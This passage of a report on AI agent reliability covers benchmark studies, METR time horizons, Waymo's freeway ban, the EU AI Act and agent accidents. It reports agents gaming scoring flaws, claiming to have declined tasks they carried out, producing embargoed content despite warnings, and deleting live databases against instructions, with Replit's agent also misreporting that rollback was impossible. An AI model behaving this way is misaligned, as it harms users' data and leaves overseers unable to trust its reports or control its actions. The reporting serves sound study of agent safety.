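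The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, but neither is true of real agents. A programming agent that mistypes a command usually sees an error message and tries again. If the 99% agent repaired nine-tenths of its errors, it would finish about 90% of its 100-step jobs. Errors also cluster. Without repairs, the agent would make about 100 errors over 100 such jobs. If these were scattered at random, they would spoil about 63 jobs, but if they all fell in ten unusually difficult jobs, the other 90 would succeed.

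Other departures from the formula make the outcome worse. An agent that opens the wrong customer's file at step 3 may carry out the next 97 steps correctly but on the wrong account. Noticing an error also helps little if the step was a payment that can't be reversed. So the formula underestimates how reliable agents are on work they can test and redo, but it is a better guide to long runs of irreversible actions.

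### Fifteen models, five runs each

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents became more reliable as they became more accurate. The researchers, all at Princeton, took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car safety, where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, also wrote "AI as Normal Technology", so the findings fit a view they already held.

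Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. The other set, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

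Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence. A separate language model checked the transcripts for broken rules.

| Dimension | What it covers | Result across model generations |
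|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar actions and at similar cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after tool faults, format changes or rewording | Most models already coped with faults and formats; rewording still hurt many |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results and separates successes from failures | Much better calibration, mixed discrimination |
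| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Far fewer violations in recent models |

The consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate over five runs, and the overall score is the average across all tasks. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because a user can plan around an agent that always fails at the same task.

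The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because the worst harm comes from rare events, which averages hide. They treat it instead as a condition that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where the most serious kind counts as 1. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would score 0.99. Including that score in the average would make a dangerous agent look better.

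### What improved and what barely did

Over two years of releases, the models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the customer-service tasks are more structured, which may make consistent behaviour easier.

Calibration clearly improved. When a recent model estimates an 80% chance of success, its actual success rate is closer to 80% than an older model's would be. The newest models also broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare.

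Consistency barely changed as ability rose. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even though the models' randomness was set to zero wherever users could change it. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a problem in more ways.

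Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. An agent that reports 80% confidence on each of ten tasks and gets eight right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which results to check or help the agent decide which tasks to decline.

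In the robustness tests, most models handled a broken tool or a rearranged database well, but surprisingly, many did worse when someone rephrased the request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Newer models were modestly better at handling rephrased requests. The weakness is awkward for a business because customers word nearly every request differently, while tools fail only occasionally.

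### Why a flat consistency score can mislead

A low consistency score is sometimes less worrying than it sounds, because consistency can fall as an agent improves. An agent that always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest has an accuracy of 50% and a perfect consistency score of 1. If its successor also solves the first 50 every time, and solves each of the others 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 90% but consistency falls to 0.68, even though the successor is at least as good at every task.

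But the older agent might still be safer to deploy. If a company knew which 50 tasks the agent always solves and gave it only those, it would never fail. If the company used the successor for everything, one job in ten would fail, and nobody could predict which. The successor is equally safe on the original 50 tasks, so the extra failures come from giving it a wider scope, which its higher accuracy makes tempting.

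The study has other limits. It used only two sets of tasks, a small sample of what agents do, and ran each with only one arrangement of tools and software around the model. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. The agents ran at a randomness setting of zero, which may have made them look more consistent than they would be when users tune them for accuracy. Faulty tests can also make agents look unreliable. When Rabanser and colleagues cut the 50 airline tasks to the 26 sound ones, almost every agent scored better on accuracy, predictability and safety.

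The sample is far too small to measure how often severe errors occur. Each model made 130 attempts under normal conditions, five at each of 26 tasks. By the 3/*n* calculation, a model with no severe violations in those attempts could still have a true rate of about 2%, and repeated runs of the same task are weaker evidence than that calculation assumes. The researchers also didn't test deliberate attacks, and the newest models they covered came out before GPT-6 Astra.

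### Whether enough ability would make agents reliable

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention unless an agent is perfectly accurate. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can claim complete confidence without ever being wrong. But current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in reliability. When an agent always fails at the same tasks, its developers can find the fault and its users can put guardrails around it, but neither is possible when it fails at different tasks on every run.

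The objection is stronger than this reply implies. Very high accuracy guarantees high consistency, because an agent that succeeds in 99% of runs overall cannot score below (2 × 0.99 − 1)² ≈ 0.96 on consistency. A company's refund requests also don't get harder when researchers write harder benchmarks. If the job stays the same, agents may well become consistent at it within a few more generations of models.

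With broad access, however, people give an agent new kinds of work as it improves, so it keeps meeting tasks at which it is only fairly good. High accuracy also doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the standard for reliability should rise with autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but is unacceptable when it works alone.

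### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known evidence of rapid progress is METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's results to predict its chance of success from the time a person would need. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

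Models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may also not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time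 horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the best models' recent gains more impressive, since they passed 30 minutes some time ago.

### What a 50% horizon leaves out

The 27 hours and the five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 are the time a person would take, and agents are usually much faster. The chance of success also varies among 27-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always solved a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

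A more recent model shows the same mixture on longer tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. It could solve 14 of METR's 19 tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, but Cotra counted only four that it solved reliably. The count of reliably solved tasks is more relevant to deciding what to leave running unattended, though the larger count is more informative for forecasting AI progress.

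All failures also count equally toward the horizon, whether the agent gives up or wipes the disk. On tasks of eight hours or more, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. An agent might, for instance, exploit a flaw in the scoring without doing the work. METR looks for such cases and corrects them, but an ordinary company may have no reviewers to catch them.

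Most of METR's tasks are self-contained software problems with clear instructions, and horizons vary widely between kinds of work. In a note by one of the original paper's main authors, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. These figures date from January, and the horizons have surely risen since. They are still a reason not to treat one number as a measure of competence across a broad scope, because an agent with access to a company's whole computer system will be given both work where its horizon is long and work where it is short.

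Performance also lags on tasks that require judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. An agent that makes this kind of mistake may carry out every step competently while pursuing the wrong goal.

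### Horizons at higher success rates

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. The figures for the first two models below come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum note that quotes METR's results. The last row comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report, as relayed by Metavert.

| Measurement | 50% success | 80% success | How many times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
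| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | About 12 hours | About 1.5 hours | 8 |

Between the last two rows, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than fourfold. That would fit the Princeton finding that reliability lags behind ability, but three uncertain measurements on a changing set of tasks can't establish it. According to Metavert, the 50% horizon is usually four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. At that ratio, the 27-hour horizon at 50% success would correspond to roughly three to seven hours at 80%.

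An 80% success rate is still a poor standard for paying suppliers. The METR note says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly those where reliability is critical and the result is hard to check. METR reports no 99% horizon and its existing data cannot supply one, so any figure is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the assumed curve. For May 2026, METR found a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. If the risk of failure were constant for each minute of the task, much as in the *p*ⁿ formula, the 50% figure would imply a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, but it would also imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, well above what METR found. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through both of its figures, would put the 99% horizon at about 44 seconds.

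METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same path as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. This is a reason for optimism, because agents would then eventually become reliable at tasks they now complete only some of the time. With a doubling every 3.6 months, an eightfold gap is a delay of about 11 months, and even the gap between 12 hours and 44 seconds would take only three years to close.

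This is the best argument that near-total competence may emerge on its own, and it depends heavily on the fitted curve. The METR note warns that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate, because the curve has too few parameters to fit high and low success rates separately. Improving on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. The similarity between the trends may therefore come partly from the method.

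The hypothetical company with a million agent actions a day needed about 3,000 times fewer errors to get down to one irreversible mistake a year. If the optimistic reading is right, and the error rate on its existing work halved each time the horizon doubled, that would take about three and a half years. It would take about five if errors fell along the shallower curve that fits METR's May figures. Either wait is short by the standards of most industries, but the company would make many irreversible mistakes in the meantime, and it would have to keep the agents' scope unchanged throughout.

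### Agents on real work

Records from inside AI companies show a larger gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents perform in its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Several of these jobs may use the same model.

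*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such internal data with extrapolations of METR's trend. For models of matching ability, the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

The comparison exaggerates METR's error somewhat. Naam's reconstruction gives the best model an 80% horizon of nearly 27 hours in September, which is about what METR reported in November for 50% success. Internal work may also include tasks that nobody could have completed, a criticism Naam discusses. Even so, METR's figures would put the 80% horizon at three hours or more, so a gap of well over tenfold remains. Much of that gap probably comes from the difference between tidy tasks and real ones. For example, a researcher's request may depend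 on last week's conversation, and METR deliberately avoids that in its tasks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. That standard is demanding, and most of the work that companies delegate is easier than research, but an agent with read access to everything a researcher uses will receive research tasks too.

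### Measuring rare failures

Testing directly for 99% reliability would be expensive. The METR note estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail about three of them, so three broken tasks would double its apparent failure rate. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every measured 99% horizon would be zero. If one skilled person attempted each task, 300 four-hour tasks would take 1,200 hours of paid work. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

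To judge whether broad deployment is safe, researchers would need to count severe mistakes separately as well as measure success rates. They would need to run successive generations of models on the same jobs in a simulated company where agents can move money and delete records. If ordinary failures fell from 10% to 1% while severe ones fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, safety would be improving at the same pace as ability. If severe mistakes stayed at 0.1%, a better model would finish more work but still need the same barriers. Showing that the rate was below 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a severe mistake. Agents work quickly enough to make this feasible in a simulation, but the simulated company would contain only the rare situations its builders had thought of.

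Records of real work would help with the rest. OpenAI and Google already publish some of their agents' internal success rates. They could also report how serious each failure was and whether anyone could undo it, and rerun a fixed sample of old tasks with each new model. Without that sample, a real improvement could go unnoticed because staff give better agents harder work, or a company could mistake easier assignments for an improvement.

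## Can the limits of an agent's competence be drawn and recognised?

An agent that does some kinds of work badly can still be safe if something keeps it away from that work. People can set a boundary beforehand, or the agent can recognise that a task is beyond its competence and stop. Self-driving cars are the best test of a boundary set beforehand, because their makers have to decide where the cars may drive, and the cars have now covered hundreds of millions of miles.

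### Driving in some places or everywhere

The *operational design domain* of an automated driving feature is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The industry's usual scale of automation, from Level 0 to Level 5, comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a guide by an association of engineers. The top three levels differ in what happens at the edge of the domain:

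- At Level 3, the car drives itself within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes a traffic-jam feature that alerts the driver when the traffic clears, the highway is about to end or a snowstorm begins.
- At Level 4, the car also drives only within its domain, but it has to bring itself to safety without help if it leaves the domain or something breaks.
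- At Level 5, the car can drive anywhere a person could, so it has no domain to leave.

Level 5 is near-total competence at driving. Level 4 is much easier to reach, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates at that level.

SAE calls a safe stop a "minimal risk condition", a term the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) considers ambiguous. A car that stops on a quiet side street is fairly safe, for example, but one that stops in the fast lane at night is not. In an earlier edition, SAE International (2016) treats driving and reaching a safe stop as separate functions, and warns that a system capable of one may not be capable of the other. A Level 4 car therefore doesn't have to drive through snow, but it does have to recognise snow early enough to stop somewhere sensible.

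### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo reports that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. The difference is 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, the reduction was 95%. Waymo produced these figures itself, but *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurers' research institute IIHS, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. It counted 64 crashes that were probably serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

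These are very good results for city driving. They are much less informative about freeways, since Waymo drew its human benchmarks from surface streets, at least in an earlier version of the analysis. Waymo had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo's freeway trouble began on 18 May, when its cars drove into active construction zones. Some had passed signs closing the ramps (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo recalled the cars in June. A robotaxi recall usually means new software. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another car appeared to try to get past a highway patrol officer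 who was holding back traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). The ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every state. This was its second freeway halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

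Waymo then issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for driving in closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, but it was still working on a remedy (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

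### Edges that move

The three cars on Route 101 never left their domain as drawn on a map, because Waymo had permission to use that freeway, but the closure temporarily changed part of the road. Whether or not Waymo's engineers counted construction closures as inside the domain, the cars had to interpret the signs and cones, either to drive through the area correctly or to keep out of it. A boundary that people draw beforehand therefore still depends on the system's own judgement wherever the system has to interpret where the edge is.

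The same distinction applies to an office agent. The purchasing agent below is invented.

| Kind of edge | Self-driving car | Purchasing agent | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Which roads it may use | Which suppliers it may pay | A list |
| Measurable | Speed | Size of the payment | Ordinary software |
| Open to interpretation | A closed lane, an officer's hand signal | A suspicious invoice, an ambiguous request | The system itself, another model or a person |

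Permissions can enforce the limits in the top two rows. Much of the trouble will come from the bottom row, where one repair may not be enough. Waymo's corrections after May, for example, did not prevent the November incidents. Because all the cars in the fleet run the same software, if one car mishandles a kind of closure, the others probably will too.

A stated domain still helped a great deal. It let California withdraw freeways without closing the city service, where the evidence of safety is strongest. The state did this before anyone had reported an injury from the closed-lane fault. A regulator would struggle to do the same with an agent whose owner had never stated what it was for. However, withdrawing freeways left the fault with hand signals inside the domain, because police officers direct traffic on city streets too.

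### Letting the agent decline

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when it is confident enough. It gives each task a confidence score, and a person sets the threshold below which it must decline or ask for help. If *N* tasks contain *F* failures, and the agent declines *D* tasks that would have included *d* of those failures, then

failure rate on the remaining tasks = (*F* − *d*) / (*N* − *D*)

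Suppose an agent has 1,000 tasks and would fail 100 of them. It declines the 200 it is least sure of.

| What its confidence is worth | Failures among the 200 declined | Failures among the other 800 | Failure rate on those 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 20 | About 80 | 10% |
| A good deal | 80 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 0% |

If the agent's confidence carries no information about whether it will succeed, declining tasks reduces the work done without making the remaining tasks safer. Even in the middle row, the agent declines 120 tasks that it would have done correctly. If a person spends five minutes on each declined task, all 200 take nearly 17 hours. That is 12.5 minutes per failure avoided in the middle row and 50 minutes when confidence is uninformative.

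The threshold should depend on what a mistake costs. An agent should ask whenever

chance of failure × cost of failure > cost of asking

If asking costs $10 and a mistake costs $500, the agent should ask whenever it thinks the chance of failure is above 2%. For a $50,000 mistake, the threshold falls to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Confirming a failure rate that low would take about 15,000 similar jobs without a failure, by the earlier 3/*n* calculation. Confidence scores are therefore useful for moderately expensive mistakes, but for the worst ones it is better to require approval however sure the agent is. The agent was also fairly confident in the 20 cases that still failed in the middle row, so a supervisor who relies on its confidence will not expect those failures.

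Calibration makes it possible to choose a sensible threshold, but declining does no good without discrimination, where the Princeton researchers found only mixed progress.

### Whether agents stop at the right moments

A confidence score concerns a whole task, but an agent often discovers the reason to stop only after it has started. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentAbstain* with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to proceed. In one pair, the agent must write a briefing based on an approved 2024 document. In the altered version, the file is labelled 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

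An agent passes a pair only if it does the ordinary task and refuses or asks for clarification on the altered one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, the models passed 45.7% of pairs, acting correctly on 80.6% of the ordinary tasks but stopping correctly on only 59.1% of the altered ones.

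How well they did depended mostly on the reason for stopping:

| Reason to stop | Average share of pairs passed |
|---|---|
| A necessary tool is missing or broken | 61% |
| The possible harm is out of proportion to the task | 46% |
| Information is missing, ambiguous or conflicting | 40% |
| The instructions contradict one another | 33% |

A missing tool is hard to overlook because the agent cannot finish without it, but an agent given contradictory instructions can follow one of them and produce something that looks finished. The models were also no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, than with tasks that only asked for a report. This is worrying if people expect agents to slow down before irreversible actions.

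Some agents noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it went ahead and then told the user it had declined. This was the rarest failure and probably the worst, because the user would have no reason to check.

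In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared during the work, the agent had already seen it but carried on. In one case, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. This is partly encouraging, because an agent that ignores a warning might improve with different training or a check outside the model, while one that never sees the warning needs better information.

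From one generation to the next, Claude models became 13 percentage points better at stopping correctly and Gemini models 22 points better, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at stopping. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that stopped correctly (79.0%) more often than it acted correctly (76.5%). Agents can evidently learn to stop, but they don't reliably get better at it as they become more capable.

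The benchmark makes agents look somewhat worse than they are. In 18% of the runs that called for stopping, the agent took no harmful action but didn't explain that it had stopped, which Liu and colleagues count as a failure. If those runs count as safe, agents avoided a bad outcome about 78% of the time. AI wrote the tasks, although human reviewers judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, also helped to grade the responses. All 17 models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra.

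A larger problem is that half the benchmark's tasks require the agent to stop, far more than in ordinary work. Suppose only 100 of a company's 10,000 jobs require it. An agent that recognises 90 of them, and wrongly stops on 5% of the others, raises 495 false alarms. About 85% of its stops would be unnecessary, and staff would soon tell it to continue without checking why it had stopped. Anthropic's count of Claude Code's pauses doesn't separate necessary pauses from false alarms.

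### Making it safe to stop

Stopping is often harmless for an agent that has only read files, but an agent that stops after moving half the records from one database to another may leave the company with two incomplete copies. SAE's distinction between driving and stopping safely is therefore useful for office agents too, and a developer should test both whether an agent can do its task and whether it can stop safely.

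The order of steps makes a large difference to whether an agent can stop safely. An agent that finds and holds a new flight before cancelling the old one can stop at almost any point without stranding the passenger. Software outside the model can enforce this order by refusing a cancellation until the new booking exists. Liu and colleagues describe a more general proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint before each action. The checkpoint blocks the action if the instructions are incomplete, if the agent hasn't verified something important or if it lacks the authority to act. The agent must then ask for clarification, investigate further or hand over to a person.

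A rule about flight bookings is easy to write because the developer knows what a safe order looks like. A general agent would need such a rule for each kind of irreversible action, but not for every task that might lead to one. That is much less work, provided the agent can take only a limited range of irreversible actions.

### "Intended purpose" in European law

The European Union's AI Act already requires the providers of some AI systems to state a kind of domain, called the *intended purpose*. This is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, including the conditions in which people should use the system. A system counts as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. High-risk systems have to meet stricter requirements,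 such as human oversight.

General-purpose systems are hard to fit into this scheme because their makers advertise them for almost everything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat such a system as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out the high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. Suppose a company sells an office agent that can "handle anything on your desk". If its terms forbid using the agent for recruitment but its promotional video shows the agent ranking job applications, the agent would be high-risk under the draft.

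A customer who adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use may have to take over the provider's duties. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules, because the draft treats components that jointly influence a sensitive decision as one system, as the compliance company Secure Privacy explains. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that having a person approve each decision doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because the Act requires human oversight of systems in that category.

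These rules give companies a good reason to define what their agents are for, but they do not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, so the requirements for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The amendment also moved machinery to a group of products that mostly follow their own safety laws, so for most purposes the Act will not directly govern AI in factory machines.

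One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's researchers keep up to date. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding even when final.

An intended purpose is also a much weaker limit than an operational design domain. A Level 4 car is supposed to detect that it is leaving its domain and stop. An agent sold for scheduling meetings may comply when a user asks it to rank job applicants, unless its developer has built in a block. The legal categories also describe how sensitive a use is, not how well the agent does it. A customer-service agent can stay within its intended purpose and still handle a refund dispute badly. The Act partly reflects how poorly purposes describe general AI, since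 its separate rules for general-purpose *models* depend on the models' capabilities.

### Stating a domain for a general agent

Driving is a single task, and engineers can describe most of its conditions with a manageable list of roads, speeds and weather. Nobody has a similar list for everything that might arrive in a company's inbox, so a developer who tried to define the domain of "office work" would end up with something too vague to test.

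It is much more practical to state a domain for the actions an agent may take. A purchasing agent could read anything relevant and suggest whatever it liked, but pay an invoice only if

1. the supplier is already on the company's list,
2. the amount is under $2,000 and matches an order,
3. the supplier's bank details have not changed for 90 days, and
4. the warehouse has recorded the delivery.

Ordinary software can check all four conditions without understanding the invoice, and any payment that fails one goes to a person. The agent can still think broadly, while the company has a boundary that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The rule would still allow a payment for goods that turned out to be faulty, so the company might add a fifth condition, and then a sixth after the next mistake. Each condition makes the agent safer but leaves more work for people. With enough of them, the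 payment side of the agent resembles one of Drexler's services.

This approach suits payments, deletions and access rights, where the dangerous step is a recognisable action with conditions that software can check. It suits negotiation and legal advice poorly, because the harm may come from what an ordinary-looking email says. There, a company has to rely on the agent's ability to recognise its limits, or have a person read the email before it goes out. So a general agent can have a stated domain for some of its irreversible actions, but probably not yet for all the work it can do.

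### How to test a boundary

A company could first check whether different people interpret the boundary of the agent's domain in the same way. Two employees would independently sort 500 past jobs into those inside the domain and those outside it. If they disagreed about 100 of the jobs, the boundary would be too unclear to test, and the company should rewrite it before judging the agent.

The agent would then work through a realistic mixture of jobs in a simulation, with perhaps one in a hundred outside the domain. Testers would record how often it stopped before doing anything irreversible, how often it stopped without good reason, and how many serious mistakes it made on jobs inside the domain. They should also publish how much the failure rate falls as the agent declines more work, so that buyers could see how well its confidence predicts its success.

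People who had no part in building the agent should write many of the test jobs that fall outside its competence. Developers tend to test the limits they already know about, and an agent may learn to recognise those without learning to recognise new ones. The testers would repeat the test with new jobs after each change of model or tools. If, over several versions, the agent kept stopping in time on kinds of job its developers had never seen, that would be good evidence that a general agent can recognise the limits of its competence. If it stopped only on familiar kinds, the company should let it act alone only where ordinary software can check the boundary.

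## What has gone wrong when agents had access to live computer systems

In the best-known accidents with agents, ordinary software could have blocked the harmful action, but nobody had set it up to do so. Supporters of containment expect companies to keep an agent's failures small and reversible, and these accidents test that expectation. Most of the owners below got their data back, though two of them had at first believed the loss was permanent. Restoring a database did not undo what had happened to customers in the meantime.

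### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, whose tools let people make software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

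Replit's agent could reach the live data because Replit apps then used a single database for both testing and real use, which SaaStr hadn't realised. The agent ran destructive commands when some of its queries returned nothing. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and Replit's software didn't enforce it.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered databases. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told users that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents.

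Masad acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. The often repeated detail that the agent "panicked" is less well supported, because it comes from the agent's own answers to Lemkin's questions. A language model can write a convincing explanation of its behaviour that has little to do with the cause.

### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending went down for 13 hours. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported in February that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*, citing the Financial Times, says the task was to fix a minor bug. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding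 agent's mistake* says Kiro had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than expected.

Amazon blames the outage on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It adds that the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, that no customer contacted the company about it, and that the second outage the newspaper reported never happened. But Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, so it and the newspaper mostly disagree about what to call the cause.

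Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed again in March, this time over outages in Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal briefing had described a "trend of incidents" involving, among other things, "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that only one of the recent outages involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. It said that in that case an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's account is right, keeping a person in charge of every action did not prevent the outage, because the person trusted the advice.

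### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a statement he wrote before anyone had recovered the data. Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab. Together they give this sequence:

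1. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
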